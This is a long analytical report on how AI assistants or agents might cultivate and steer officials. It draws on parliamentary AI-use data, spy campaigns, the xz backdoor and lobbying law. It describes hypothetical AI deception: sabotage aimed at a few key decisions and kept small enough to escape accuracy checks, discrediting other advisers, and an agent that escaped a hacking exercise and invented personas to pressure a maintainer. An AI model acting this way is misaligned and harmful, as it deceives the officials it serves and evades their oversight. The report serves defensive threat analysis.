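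The 2021 figures measure false alarms, because politicians did not yet have chatbots that could write such texts. After subtracting them, about 8% of Swedish motions and 13% of British statements in the latest period have at least one AI-written paragraph. In the Swedish news article *Allt fler motioner skrivs med AI* ("More and more motions are written with AI"), Delaryd (2026) puts the Swedish total at around 300 motions in the last parliamentary year.

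The British figures are less certain than Sweden's, which cover more texts and include fewer false alarms. The share of British statements with a suspicious paragraph rose by more than a percentage point in 2022, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. Part of the later increase may therefore come from changes in the subjects or style of the statements. The 2.1% for whole texts in 2026 covers only four months and probably amounts to about half a dozen statements.

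The researchers searched the texts for the names of chatbots and related terms, checked every match by hand, and found no disclosure of AI use. Guidelines for parliaments recommend but do not require that members disclose AI use. Members may also have reasons not to disclose it, since nearly half of UK respondents in one survey that Suvanto and colleagues cite did not support parliamentarians using AI assistants.

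### Did the assistants change any decisions?

The parliamentary study identifies text that AI probably wrote, but it doesn't show whether AI influenced the position the text takes. A member who has wanted a new railway for ten years may ask a chatbot to turn three notes into a motion, which will contain a lot of AI text but no AI influence on the proposal. The classifier would give the same result if the member had asked the chatbot what to propose. The result also doesn't show whether the member or an aide used the AI.

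An AI assistant that drafts motions could affect politics even if it never suggested an idea. If a motion takes ten minutes to write instead of three hours, members of parliament may submit some that they would otherwise have dropped. This influence would resemble the free labour that Hall and Deardorff describe, except that no lobbyist would have chosen which causes to help. Parliament would still have to vote on each motion.

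Researchers could look for such changes in the same public archive by comparing each member's motions before and after AI text first appears in them. They could check whether the member writes more motions, moves to new subjects or takes positions closer to those of other AI users. The last check would be the most useful. If members of rival parties started using the same assistant and their positions then converged on questions where their parties disagree, the assistant would be a plausible cause, though a change in public opinion could have the same effect.

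Errors would be another sign that an office had stopped checking AI answers. A false figure from a chatbot can enter a motion whether or not anyone intends it. Suvanto and colleagues cite a 2025 European Broadcasting Union project in which journalists evaluated more than 3,000 AI responses. Nearly half had at least one significant problem, and a fifth had major accuracy errors. Assistants have improved since then, and the project did not track whether any of these answers reached official documents. But at such error rates, an office that copied answers without checking them would soon publish a mistake.

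### Why good advice invites deference

As assistants make fewer mistakes, checking them becomes harder to justify. Suppose an official's own judgement is right in 80 of 100 decisions and an assistant's advice is right in 90. If the official overrules the assistant whenever they disagree, the official will be right 80 times, compared with 90 for always following the advice. Even a conscientious official therefore has good reason to defer, unless they can tell in which disagreements they are likely to be right.

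Now suppose the assistant gives deliberately bad advice on five of the 100 decisions. It would otherwise have been right on four or five of those, so its score falls from 90 to about 85 or 86, which is still better than the official could do alone. The official would have trouble noticing the drop, because chance alone typically moves a score of 90 up or down by about three points over 100 decisions. Many government decisions have no clear right answer, or produce results only years later, which makes the drop even harder to notice.

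Counting decisions also ignores how much each one matters. The five might include that year's only decision on whether to restrict the company that makes the assistant. An official who judged the assistant by its overall record, as the politician in Rushing's story does, would be judging it mostly on routine questions, where it had no reason to mislead anyone.

Real officials have more reason to question an assistant's advice than the official in this example, who knows nothing that the assistant doesn't. They often have private information, such as what a coalition partner will accept. They also answer for the result, which gives them a reason to understand the advice before they follow it. An official could also use assistants from two companies and concentrate on the decisions where they disagree. This would catch most of the bad advice, as long as the two assistants didn't make the same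 mistakes.

### Reliance without cultivation

An office can come to depend on an AI without the AI doing anything to cause it, just as people rely on satellite navigation. The share of AI text in motions would rise in the same way if every assistant were entirely honest, so the rise doesn't show that assistants are cultivating the people they advise.

It would also look the same if one of them were not, so the figures are a poor reason for confidence. Reliance completes the fourth step of the threat, whatever caused it. To tell the two situations apart, investigators would need evidence of how the AI behaves once people rely on it. They could ask it the same question under the names of rival offices and compare the answers, or check whether its mistakes consistently favour one company or policy. The office's stored conversations with the assistant might contain such evidence, but a member's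 published motions do not.

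## Case reports of people cultivated by message, and the warning signs they give

Spies and at least one saboteur have gained valuable things from people they apparently never met, mostly by writing to them. As far as anyone knows, humans ran these operations, so they are evidence of what messages can achieve, but only indirect evidence of what an AI could. But the operations went much further than the AI agents that emailed Shevlin and Schneier, and one lasted more than two years.

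### Experts who answered questions

In October 2022, the foreign affairs analyst Daniel DePetris received an email that seemed to come from Jenny Town, the director of 38 North, a think tank that studies North Korea. It asked him to write an article, a normal request in his line of work. When he contacted Town with questions, he learned that she had never asked for the article and that someone was targeting her too. According to Insurance Journal's *North Korean Cyber Spies' New Tactic* (2022), the sender was probably a North Korean spy who wanted to know what DePetris thought.

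The suspected group, which researchers call Kimsuky or Thallium, had spent years tricking people into giving up their passwords. In January 2022 it also began asking experts for their opinions. North Korea has denied any involvement in cyber crime.

The emails usually start with a small request. The FBI's *North Korea Using Social Engineering to Enable Hacking of Think Tanks* (2023), an advisory by American and South Korean agencies, reprints several. In one, a supposed journalist asks for answers to three questions about current events within five days. In another, a supposed think-tank official asks for comments on a draft and claims to have agreed with every sentence of the expert's earlier article. If the expert doesn't answer, the senders will probably write again two or three days later.

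Some requests were much larger, and Town said that analysts had written full reports or manuscript reviews before they realised what had happened. About three weeks after DePetris received the fake commission, someone impersonated him and offered other people $300 to review a manuscript, and also asked them to recommend more reviewers. The group never paid anyone, according to James Elliott, whose team at Microsoft tracks it. For some experts, believing that a respected colleague wanted their opinion was enough reason to help. North Korea got candid views from people with influence in foreign governments.

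Security software was unlikely to catch these emails because many contained no harmful link or file. The recipient had to notice a wrong address or, like DePetris, ask the supposed sender. Elliott said the attackers were having "a ton of success", and Microsoft had identified several experts who sent the attackers information. But nobody knows how many other recipients ignored the emails, so we can't calculate a success rate.

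Most of these exchanges were too short to count as cultivation. The spies didn't have to earn the experts' trust because they posed as Town, whom the experts already trusted. The UK's National Protective Security Authority, which advises politicians on such threats, similarly distinguishes "elicitation", which is manipulating someone into sharing information, for example in a seemingly casual conversation, from "cultivation", which is building a deep relationship over a long time (quoted in House of Lords Library, 2026). An AI could impersonate someone as easily as a spy can, but the deception might end the next time the expert spoke to the real person.

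In October 2026, the security company Proofpoint reported that hackers it links to China had tried a similar approach on people who work on AI policy, posing as AI experts, including the former White House official Lynne Parker. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* that they also pretended to work for Anthropic. *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) describes messages that proposed joint projects on AI before directing people to websites that steal passwords. Beijing has long denied carrying out such operations.

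Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026) reports that the hackers targeted fewer than ten people, including experts on export controls and AI regulation. The hackers wanted passwords rather than lasting relationships, so this is weak evidence about cultivation. But it suggests that hackers already find it worthwhile to tailor their approach to a few people who advise on AI policy.

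### Recruiters on LinkedIn

In November 2025, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned Parliament about two recruiters on LinkedIn who used the names Amanda Qiu and Shirly Shen. MI5 said China's Ministry of State Security controlled their accounts. According to the message sent to members of both Houses, which STV News printed in *MPs and Lords warned by MI5 over Chinese espionage using recruitment headhunters*, the aim was to gather information and "lay the groundwork for long-term relationships".

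The recruiters often approached people around the politicians. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, told the House of Commons that parliamentary staff, economists and think-tank employees had become targets "for their networks and access to politicians", according to Parallel Parliament's *China Espionage* (2025). An AI that followed lobbying research would also approach these gatekeepers and brokers first.

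The relationship starts with an offer of easy work. In 2024 Qiu wrote to James Price, a former government adviser, about a consultancy role that "won't take much of your time". According to *How Chinese spies seek state secrets with LinkedIn ‘headhunters’*, the recruiter passes anyone who replies to an intelligence officer posing as a manager or client. The officer commissions a first report and then keeps asking for more.

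The intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, described the later stages in a June 2026 bulletin. In the version in the Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*, the candidate writes a trial report on a subject such as international trade. The recruiter then says the client needs more privileged information for further reports. At some point, the conversation moves to an encrypted messaging app. Each report earns the candidate from a few hundred to several thousand dollars, often paid from the account of someone the candidate has never met.

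The trial report may contain nothing secret, so the writer has little reason to refuse. By the time the client asks for something that isn't public, the writer has a well-paid job to lose. In Loury's account, Epstein's contacts accepted favours in a similar way, because each step seemed minor to them. But the recruiters offered money from the start, and the money may explain most of their success. In *Beijing’s agents tried to recruit me on LinkedIn* (Armstrong), a think-tank employee describes an offer of $1,500 to $3,000 for six to ten pages.

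Most of the people who have spoken publicly didn't take the offer. Price took Qiu's messages for spam or something worse and stopped responding. An aide to the Conservative MP Neil O'Brien never answered Shen. Qiu's profile contained odd AI-generated pictures, and she had forgotten to delete the prompt "suggested hashtags" from some posts. But the Five Eyes agencies say they have identified people who did such work, some of whom faced prosecution or lost their jobs or security clearances. The UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK*, which announced the MI5 warning, doesn't explain how MI5 found the two accounts.

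The published figures are for people approached, not people recruited. The Independent's *MI5 boss says Chinese espionage in UK on ‘epic’ scale* reports that in 2023 the head of MI5 said Chinese spies had contacted more than 20,000 people in Britain online. The China Project's *TikTok is the focus of U.S. lawmakers* puts the number at 10,000 or more in Germany and 4,000 in France. Luke de Pulford, who runs an international group of legislators concerned about China, said that China sends tens of thousands of messages and is satisfied if "one or two come back". Taken literally, his figures imply roughly one success in ten thousand attempts, but he had not measured a success rate and was making the point that a few successes justify the effort.

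### Two years of help with xz

The best-documented case of cultivation by message involves xz, a file compression tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin, who had helped design its file format in the 2000s, maintained it as an unpaid hobby. Anyone could suggest a change, and Collin decided which to accept. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses public emails and project records to trace how a contributor using the name Jia Tan gained control.

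| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless change |
| April to June 2022 | Accounts in other names complain about slow progress |
| June 2022 | Collin calls Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already" |
| December 2022 | Jia Tan adds changes directly to the project |
| March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a new version for the first time |
| February 2024 | Jia Tan adds a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers |
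| March 2024 | Andres Freund, a software developer, discovers it |

Jia Tan first asked Collin only to accept a small file. More changes followed, and the early ones still look harmless. Collin gained a diligent helper for a project he no longer had enough time for. In May 2022, less than seven months after the first message, he wrote that his resources were too limited and that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in the future.

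Meanwhile, an account in the name of Jigar Kumar complained that changes took too long, and later accused Collin of having lost interest. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do. Two weeks later, someone called Dennis Ens sympathized and urged him to hand over part of the project. The security journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, so they probably belonged to invented people.

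The timeline's comment on this pressure is "It worked." The pressure probably sped things up, but Collin had suggested a bigger role for Jia Tan before most of it began. Jia Tan's useful work might have been enough to earn that role without the complaints, only later. Much of that help was in private messages, which the timeline doesn't include.

Once in charge, Jia Tan used the position to approach people who had no part in the original relationship. A few days after releasing the compromised version, they began emailing a developer at Fedora, a widely used version of Linux, to get it included there. A maintainer's request carries more authority than a stranger's. Burt advised outsiders to borrow the standing of a well-placed sponsor, and in his terms Jia Tan had borrowed the standing of an established project.

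Freund found the backdoor about five weeks after its release, while investigating why some software responded slowly. According to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*, he recognised that he had found it by accident and only through many coincidences. Nobody had grown suspicious of the relationship itself. The years spent cultivating one decision maker could also have been wasted for an unrelated reason, because other developers were about to change another piece of software in a way that would apparently have made the backdoor useless.

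Mythos 5, the agent that broke out of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, also invented people to put pressure on a software maintainer. It failed where Jia Tan succeeded, possibly because it spent days on the attempt instead of years and had no record of useful work to rely on. Two cases are far too few to establish this, but if it is correct, patience matters more than skill at deception, and an AI agent that can do useful work cheaply could be patient with many maintainers at once.

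### From spies to AI

The xz case comes closest to matching the full threat model. A stranger got a reply, earned trust, became someone the decision maker relied on and used that position, apparently without a meeting. So written contact can be enough for all of these steps. The spies who questioned experts and recruited analysts mostly wanted information, and neither case includes evidence that they changed a policy.

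Collin was also an easier target than a minister would be. He worked largely alone, was short of time and could hand over authority without asking anyone. A legislator can't appoint a helpful stranger to share their office. The closest equivalent in government may be a small, overworked team that drafts technical rules, where someone who reliably supplied good text could gradually become the person everyone consults.

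We can't tell from these cases how often cultivation fails, because most failures go unreported, as with the AI agents' emails. The public record might look much as it does now if the people behind Jia Tan had tried the same thing on fifty other projects and failed, or if they had succeeded elsewhere and nobody had noticed. So we don't know whether the known cases make the threat look larger or smaller than it is.

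Intelligence services that can meet people in person still do so. Nathan Gill, the former leader of Reform UK in Wales, was sentenced to ten and a half years in prison after admitting that he took bribes for pro-Russian interviews and speeches. PoliticsHome describes Russia's usual methods as cultivating individuals and giving them cash, more often face to face. This suggests that messages are an easy way to reach many people but a poor substitute for meeting a few. An AI correspondent can't meet anyone in person, unless it works for a principal who can send someone.

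### Signs in a single relationship

Many of the signs that security agencies tell people to look for would apply to an AI. In 2025, MI5 advised British politicians to be wary of flattery and to record strange encounters, such as with someone who repeatedly asks to meet them alone (Al-Monitor, 2025). The UK government says this guidance focuses on behaviour, regardless of where a threat comes from. The table lists signs from the human cases and one found only in Rushing's invented story, with innocent explanations for each.

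| Sign | Evidence | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests grow from public views to private information | Documented: LinkedIn recruiters | People ask more of those who have helped them |
| The conversation moves to a private channel | Documented: recruiters' use of encrypted apps | Convenience, or a normal wish for privacy |
| Nobody can verify the correspondent's identity | Documented: fake experts, and the accounts in the xz case | Many people use pseudonyms online |
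| Unusual praise | Documented: emails to North Korea experts | Real admiration |
| Pressure to act quickly | Documented: the complaints to Collin | A real deadline |
| Reports of problems start going to the correspondent | Documented: xz | The correspondent has taken on more of the work |
| The correspondent discourages second opinions | Inferred: Rushing's story | The correspondent sincerely thinks the other adviser is wrong |

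The second-to-last row concerns Jia Tan, who arranged to receive an outside testing service's bug reports after becoming a maintainer. Any new maintainer might do this, but it also gave the attacker early warning if a test found something. A similar sign in a minister's office would be an assistant that handled complaints about its own advice.

Discouraging second opinions is probably the most worrying sign, but none of the three human cases clearly includes it. Jia Tan apparently had no need to turn Collin against other advisers, because hardly anyone else was helping him. A minister has other advisers, so an AI trying to keep its influence would have more reason to discredit them. This is an inference about motive, and a careful AI might avoid discrediting them because people would expect it.

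AI has made poor English a much less useful warning sign. The FBI advisory lists awkward English, and the Five Eyes bulletin lists spelling mistakes. Qiu and Shen wrote in broken English, which made their messages look like automated spam. Current language models write fluently, so an office that relied on this sign would miss most hostile AI correspondents and mainly flag honest people writing in a second language.

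Checking identity is also more complicated when the correspondent admits to being an AI. The official then needs to find out who set it running, what instructions it has and whether the same principal will be behind it next month. The AI may not know all of this itself, so an honest agent with an anonymous principal could fail the check just as a deceptive one would.

Most of these signs hardly apply to an AI office assistant. Its users send it private documents without being asked, it comes from a company they know, and the office pays for it expecting frequent use. An office that watched only for suspicious requests could miss an assistant that steered the office's decisions without ever requesting anything.

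### Signs within an office and across offices

An office should worry if several sources that seem independent turn out to have a single origin. Human deceivers have done this. Collin heard complaints from people the same attacker had probably invented, and the FBI advisory describes North Korean hackers who used one invented person to make contact and another to follow up.

With an AI assistant, the same thing could happen without anybody lying. Suppose a minister asks three advisers about a proposed export rule and all three recommend delaying it. The minister takes this as strong agreement, but all three are repeating one opinion they got from the same assistant. This sign is an inference, since no published case describes this happening. Someone could check for it by asking each adviser how they reached their view and looking for the same unusual figure or mistake in all three answers.

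Another inferred sign is that staff can't explain a decision without consulting the assistant. An adviser who used AI to find an argument should still be able to defend it in a meeting. If they can't, the office has probably stopped judging the advice for itself. But staff have long signed off on economic models and legal opinions they couldn't fully explain, so the sign is stronger when staff could once explain similar decisions and no longer can.

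Across offices, the main sign is that one correspondent, or one model, is writing to many people who don't know they share it. DePetris and Town discovered part of such a pattern when they spoke to each other, and DePetris quickly concluded that the campaign was widespread. Qiu had more than 500 LinkedIn connections, including people in the Conservative Party and the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation. That number proves little, since a real recruiter would also have many, but a visible network can help a stranger seem trustworthy. Someone who sees familiar names in it may assume that those people have checked who the stranger is.

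The National Protective Security Authority warns that a hostile actor may mention their association with one politician to seem credible to another, even when the first politician resists them. An AI correspondent could do this truthfully by telling a second official that it had been discussing a bill with the first, even if the first had only sent a polite acknowledgement.

If all introductions between offices went through one AI, it would have high betweenness, a measure of how many pairs of people a broker connects. The human cases show only the first steps toward that position. The person impersonating DePetris asked for the names of other reviewers, and the LinkedIn recruiters wanted to understand their targets' networks. Nobody has shown that the impersonator or the recruiters became the main link between the people they contacted.

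One office can't see this pattern from its own mail. A shared model isn't suspicious in itself, because if a few companies supply most office assistants, many offices will use the same one for ordinary commercial reasons. Stronger evidence would be private information from one office appearing in advice to another, or officials who used to call each other now communicating only through their assistants.

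### Five hundred false alarms

Even a good check for these signs would mostly catch innocent people, because few correspondents are hostile. Suppose that 10,000 people and AI agents write to a parliament and 10 of them are hostile. A check catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Since 5% of 9,990 is about 500, security staff would have some 509 cases to examine, of which 9 are real. The chance that a flagged correspondent is hostile is

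P(hostile | flagged) = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Here b is the share of correspondents who are hostile (0.001), s is the share of hostile ones that the check catches (0.9), and f is the share of innocent ones that it wrongly flags (0.05). The result is about 1.8%. The same check becomes much more useful when hostile correspondents are more common:

| Hostile correspondents | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
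|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10,000 | 9 | About 500 | 1.8% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 9 | About 50 | 15% |
| 10 of 100 | 9 | About 5 | 67% |

Warning signs should therefore work better for small groups that attackers are known to target. A specialist on North Korea has good reason to be suspicious of an email offering an unexpected commission, while the same email to a local councillor is much more likely to be genuine. Experts on AI export controls may now be closer to the specialist's position, although fewer than ten targets are known, which is too few to estimate a rate.

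A second check would also help. If it was as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's, both checks would flag about 25 innocent correspondents and 8 hostile ones, so roughly one in four of those flagged would be hostile. In practice, the mistakes would often be related. An enthusiastic campaigner who praises an official's speeches may also ask for more and more of the official's time, and both checks would then flag the same harmless person.

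False alarms affect the people wrongly suspected. The concerns listed by Britain's Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation include innocent interactions with foreign intelligence services and the possible effect of the law against foreign interference on think tanks and journalists. If an office treated 500 correspondents as suspects, some experts might stop writing to it. The staff might also stop taking the warnings seriously after the first hundred mistakes and miss real cases.

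### Friendship and good service

These warning signs produce so many false alarms because a hostile relationship develops in much the same way as a good one. Friends confide in each other, exchange favours and prefer to talk in private. People depend more on a good adviser each year. The lobbyists Hall and Deardorff describe supply free research to legislators who already agree with them, and the legislators are usually glad to have it.

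Collin's decisions made sense given what he knew. He had too little time, and a competent volunteer had done good work for months. If Jia Tan had been honest, the same messages would show a tired maintainer finding a successor. Treating every such volunteer as an attacker would leave a lot of software without maintainers.

A warning sign is useful to the extent that it is more common in hostile relationships than in honest ones. Praise is common in both, so an official can learn very little from it. A payment from an account with no clear connection to the client is harder to explain innocently. It is stronger evidence still if the supposed sender of an email says the address isn't theirs, because real colleagues rarely disown their own emails. DePetris checked this with one message to Town. Collin couldn't make an equivalent check because there was no other Jia Tan to ask, and the work he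 could inspect was good.

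## Institutional defences and the evidence for them

Collin had to judge Jia Tan alone, from only messages and code. A minister has more help, at least in principle. Lobbying law should show who is trying to influence government, disclosure rules should show whether a correspondent is an AI, and government offices and AI developers can take their own precautions. None of the studies described so far tested these defences against an AI that spent months cultivating officials, so the evidence comes mostly from the wording of the rules and from how well similar defences have worked against people.

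### Would anyone have to report an AI lobbyist?

Lobbying registers work against the sixth step, in which influence builds up unnoticed across many people. They let journalists and rivals see who is paying for influence, though they can't stop a message from arriving.

The American lobbying register covers email. The Lobbying Disclosure Act, as reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, defines a lobbying contact as any oral, written or electronic communication to certain officials, on behalf of a client, about matters such as a law, a regulation or a nomination. These officials include members of Congress and their staff. In the executive branch, the law mostly covers leaders and political appointees, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) explains that senior career civil servants generally fall outside it. An AI agent could therefore write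 for years to the career official who drafts a rule on chip exports without making a lobbying contact.

The same law defines a lobbyist as an individual who is paid by a client, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. An AI agent is presumably not an "individual", and it is not paid. Its messages create a duty to register only if they cause a human to meet the definition.

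If an employee of a lobbying firm does nothing for a client except supervise an AI agent that emails senators, all of the employee's time for that client is lobbying, even if it is only an hour a week. This assumes that the agent's emails count as the employee's own, as letters typed by a secretary presumably would. The firm would then probably have to register if it earns more than $3,500 from that client's lobbying in a quarter.

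A company that lobbies for itself could stay off the register more easily by using an AI agent. Suppose an employee works 500 hours a quarter on various tasks. Writing to all 535 members of Congress, at half an hour per letter, would take about 268 hours, more than the 100 hours that would make the employee a lobbyist. With an AI agent, the same campaign might take 10 hours. If nobody else at the company lobbied, it would have no lobbyist to register. Its lobbying costs might also stay below $16,000 a quarter, above which companies with their own lobbyists have to register.

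Even registration would reveal little about the agent's contacts. The U.S. Code requires quarterly reports to name the chambers of Congress and agencies that the lobbyists contacted, but not to give the number of messages, so a report could look the same whether an agent sent ten thousand emails or a person sent ten.

The law also exempts written answers to an official's request for specific information. An AI correspondent would therefore make fewer reportable contacts once officials found it useful enough to send it questions. An AI that pursued its own goals would make none, because it would have no client. An office assistant that answers questions from staff would also make none.

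### How much the register already misses

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checks a sample of lobbying reports every year. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) examined 101 quarterly reports and estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94% of such reports. But the law does not require GAO to look for people who failed to register, so a high percentage is weak evidence about unregistered lobbying. The prosecutors who enforce the law had one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals for the work, plus lawyers when needed, and told GAO this was adequate.

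Draca (2015), in *Empirical Research on the Revolving Door ‘Shadow Lobbyists’*, tried to detect some of the missing people. The study looked at former members of Congress and congressional staff who worked for lobbying firms but had never registered as lobbyists. If they really did very little lobbying, their arrival should barely affect what a firm earns from it. Draca tested this on 118 firms with the model

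ln(R_it) = α_i + βU_it + γO_it + τ_t + ε_it

Here R_it is the lobbying revenue of firm i in half-year t, U_it is its number of unregistered former officials, and O_it is its number of registered lobbyists. The term α_i accounts for constant differences between firms, τ_t accounts for changes that affect every firm at once, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β measures how a firm's revenue changes when it gains one unregistered former official.

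Each additional unregistered former staffer was associated with 9.7% more revenue, and each additional registered one with 7.8%. The difference could easily be due to chance. If the two groups were equally productive and the unregistered staffers spent at most a fifth of their time on lobbying, their effect should have been about a fifth as large, or 1.6%. These staffers supplied roughly a tenth of the labour at the ten firms that had the most of them.

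I would treat this result as good evidence that the register misses some valuable work, but weak evidence about how much. It doesn't prove that anyone broke the law, because a former staffer may attract clients by reputation alone, or advise registered colleagues who then make the calls. Growing firms may also hire more people of every kind, although Draca found that revenue shifted fairly abruptly around the time people joined or left.

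The number of unregistered former staffers at lobbying firms also rose, from about 50 a year before 2007 to more than 120 by the end of 2014. Draca suspects that the tighter rules Congress passed in 2007 gave people a reason to avoid registering. A special register for AI lobbying could have the same effect. Evasion would also be harder to detect, because Draca found the unregistered staffers through their firms' reported revenue, and an AI agent with no paying client generates no revenue.

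The *Lobbyist Loophole Closure Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in January 2026, would extend the Lobbying Disclosure Act to more people and activities.

### When the principal is foreign

The law on foreign agents, the source of the Quincy Institute's detailed contact counts, is much stricter. Under the U.S. *Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938*, a person who acts at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal, and tries to influence American officials or the public on policy, must register within ten days unless an exemption applies. The definitions set no minimum payment or amount of time. An American consultant who ran an AI agent for a foreign ministry would almost certainly count as a foreign agent, even if the AI wrote every message.

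But the law depends on there being such a consultant. The Act defines a "person" as an individual, an organisation or a combination of individuals, which leaves out the AI itself. If the ministry ran the agent from its own offices abroad, there might be nobody in the United States who had to register. Foreign governments have needed local intermediaries partly to work out whom to write to and how, and an AI agent could do some of that work.

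Enforcement has also weakened. According to the law firm Saul Ewing's annual review, *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), the Attorney General limited criminal charges in February 2025 to conduct resembling traditional espionage, and prosecutors brought no significant new cases that year. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Justice Department was considering a final rule that would widen exemptions for companies and law firms.

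Covert influence is hard to prove even when the suspect is human. Saul Ewing describes the trial of Linda Sun, a former aide to two governors of New York, whom prosecutors accuse of secretly working for China. They say Sun blocked Taiwanese officials' invitations to the governor, among other things. The defence argued that Sun was doing the job of a liaison to Chinese Americans. The jury could not agree on any charge, and the court has scheduled jury selection for a second trial in January 2027. An AI office assistant that lost the same invitations would be even harder to judge, because software also loses things by accident.

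### Britain and the European Union

A single message can require a business to join Britain's lobbying register, which has no test based on time spent lobbying. *Guidance from the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists* (Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists, 2025) says a business must register if it is registered for value added tax (VAT) and communicates directly with a minister or a permanent secretary (the top civil servant in a department) for a paying client. A firm whose AI agent emailed a minister would meet this test just as if its staff had sent the email.

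Most of the contacts that matter here would not appear on the British register, however. Companies that lobby for themselves don't have to register, nor do unpaid lobbyists. Messages to a special adviser, a private secretary or the minister's private office don't count either, though an AI system that builds relationships slowly would probably approach these gatekeepers first. Spotlight on Corruption's *The VAT exemption* (2025) describes a Qatar-based firm that lobbied a minister and didn't have to declare it because of the VAT rule.

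In July 2026 Britain's Ethics and Integrity Commission called for a wider register, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office "should explore sanctions" for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026). It described the existing system as "wholly inadequate" and proposed raising the maximum fine tenfold to £75,000, according to Morning Star's *Government watchdog calls for lobbying crackdown* (2026). In late November, Geoghegan wrote in *We know how to fix Westminster sleaze. Why is my government waiting?* (2026) that much of the government's promised clean-up of politics was unfinished.

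A separate British scheme for foreign influence began on 1 July 2025. People and organisations that agree to influence politics at a foreign power's direction must register within 28 days of the agreement, according to the UK government's *FIRS general factsheet*. Emails to senior officials and politicians count, but the activity must take place in the UK, according to University of Cambridge guidance. An AI agent that a foreign state runs from abroad may therefore fall outside the scheme, as it may in the United States.

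The EU has the broadest definition. The *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (European Union, 2021) defines an interest representative as any person, organisation or informal group that tries to influence EU policy or decisions, paid or not. People acting alone in a strictly personal capacity are exempt, so a student who built an agent as a hobby and let it write to members of the European Parliament might not need to register. Registration is formally voluntary, but the Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2025) explains that it is mandatory in practice for key lobbying activities. According to a summary on Parltrack, members of the European Parliament regretted that the agreement covers only the institutions' most senior staff.

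| Rules | Who would register an AI agent's contacts | Threshold | Contacts likely to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lobbying law | A firm or organisation with at least one human lobbyist | 20% of the lobbyist's time for the client, and more than $3,500 (firm) or $16,000 (in-house) a quarter | Unpaid work, and messages to most career officials |
| US foreign agents law | Whoever acts for the foreign principal | No minimum pay or time | An agent run from abroad by the principal itself |
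| UK lobbying register | A business with a paying client | VAT registration | In-house lobbying, and messages to gatekeepers |
| UK foreign influence scheme | The person or organisation that made the agreement | Direction by a foreign power | Activity outside the UK |
| EU register | Any person or group seeking influence | Depends on the activity | Individuals acting alone, and contact with junior staff |

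None of these rules requires the AI itself to register, which is sensible because a fine would not deter a program. Their main weakness is that they only work if a person or organisation can be held responsible, and in the worst version of the threat nobody asked the AI to seek influence.

### Telling people that they are writing to an AI

A duty to disclose works at the second and third steps, when a decision maker chooses whether to reply and how far to trust the sender. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people are told clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under the Act's timetable, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

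Most of the agents described earlier would pass, but Elif, the sales agent, told Danjou it was an AI only after he had replied, which would probably be too late under the European rule.

American state laws mostly protect consumers and voters. Since 2019, California has banned bots that deceive people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. The ban doesn't cover an email that asks a legislator to amend a bill. Utah's 2024 law and Maine's 2025 law concern dealings between businesses and consumers. New York's rules for companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026, but they cover services that people choose to use. An AI that posed as a policy analyst and wrote to a state senator could probably comply with all of these laws.

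Where the law requires AI systems to disclose that they are AI, posing as a human is an offence, which gives honest companies a strong reason to design products that comply. The requirement does much less to stop dishonest operators, because nobody can enforce it until someone discovers the deception, and an official who receives a well-written email usually can't tell whether a person wrote it.

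The disclosure duty adds nothing when an AI is already open about what it is. The label may make people feel a little less close to it, as in the experiment with German students, but they can still find its facts persuasive and its help useful. The official still doesn't know who is behind it. The EU's lobbying code comes closer to fixing this, because registered lobbyists must always give their name, their registration number and the organisation they represent. A rule requiring AI agents that write to officials to name a responsible person or organisation would be more useful than one that requires only the word "AI". Dishonest operators would ignore this rule too, but an office could then treat a missing name as a reason not to reply.

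### What an office can do for itself

Reporting contacts to a central log is one of the few defences aimed at the sixth step that an institution can adopt without a new law. If two legislators report messages from the same unknown correspondent, security staff can compare them. How well this works depends on how many people the correspondent writes to. Suppose that each of k recipients reports the contact with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of them report it is

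P = 1 − (1 − r)^k − kr(1 − r)^(k−1)

| People contacted | If 10% report | If 20% report |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 62% |
| 20 | 61% | 93% |

A log is therefore fairly good at exposing an AI that writes to a whole committee, but poor at exposing one that concentrates on three members. The log also depends on the AI using the same name, or at least a recognisable style, with everyone. People report contact that seems odd to them, and an official who has come to like a correspondent, or who doesn't want colleagues to know how much help they get, has little reason to report the relationship.

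Security briefings can raise the reporting rate, and they work best when they are specific. MI5 gave Parliament the names of two LinkedIn recruiters, which a member could look up in a minute. General advice to be wary of flattery is much harder to act on, and judging by the earlier arithmetic on false alarms, it would mostly cast suspicion on harmless people. Briefings also go out of date, as the advice to look for bad English has.

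Checking identity through a second channel, as DePetris did, blocks impersonation at the first two steps. The check takes almost no effort, and an office can routinely check new correspondents who ask for anything. It would not have exposed Jia Tan, however. For an AI agent that operates openly, the equivalent check is to question its principal through a channel the agent can't read.

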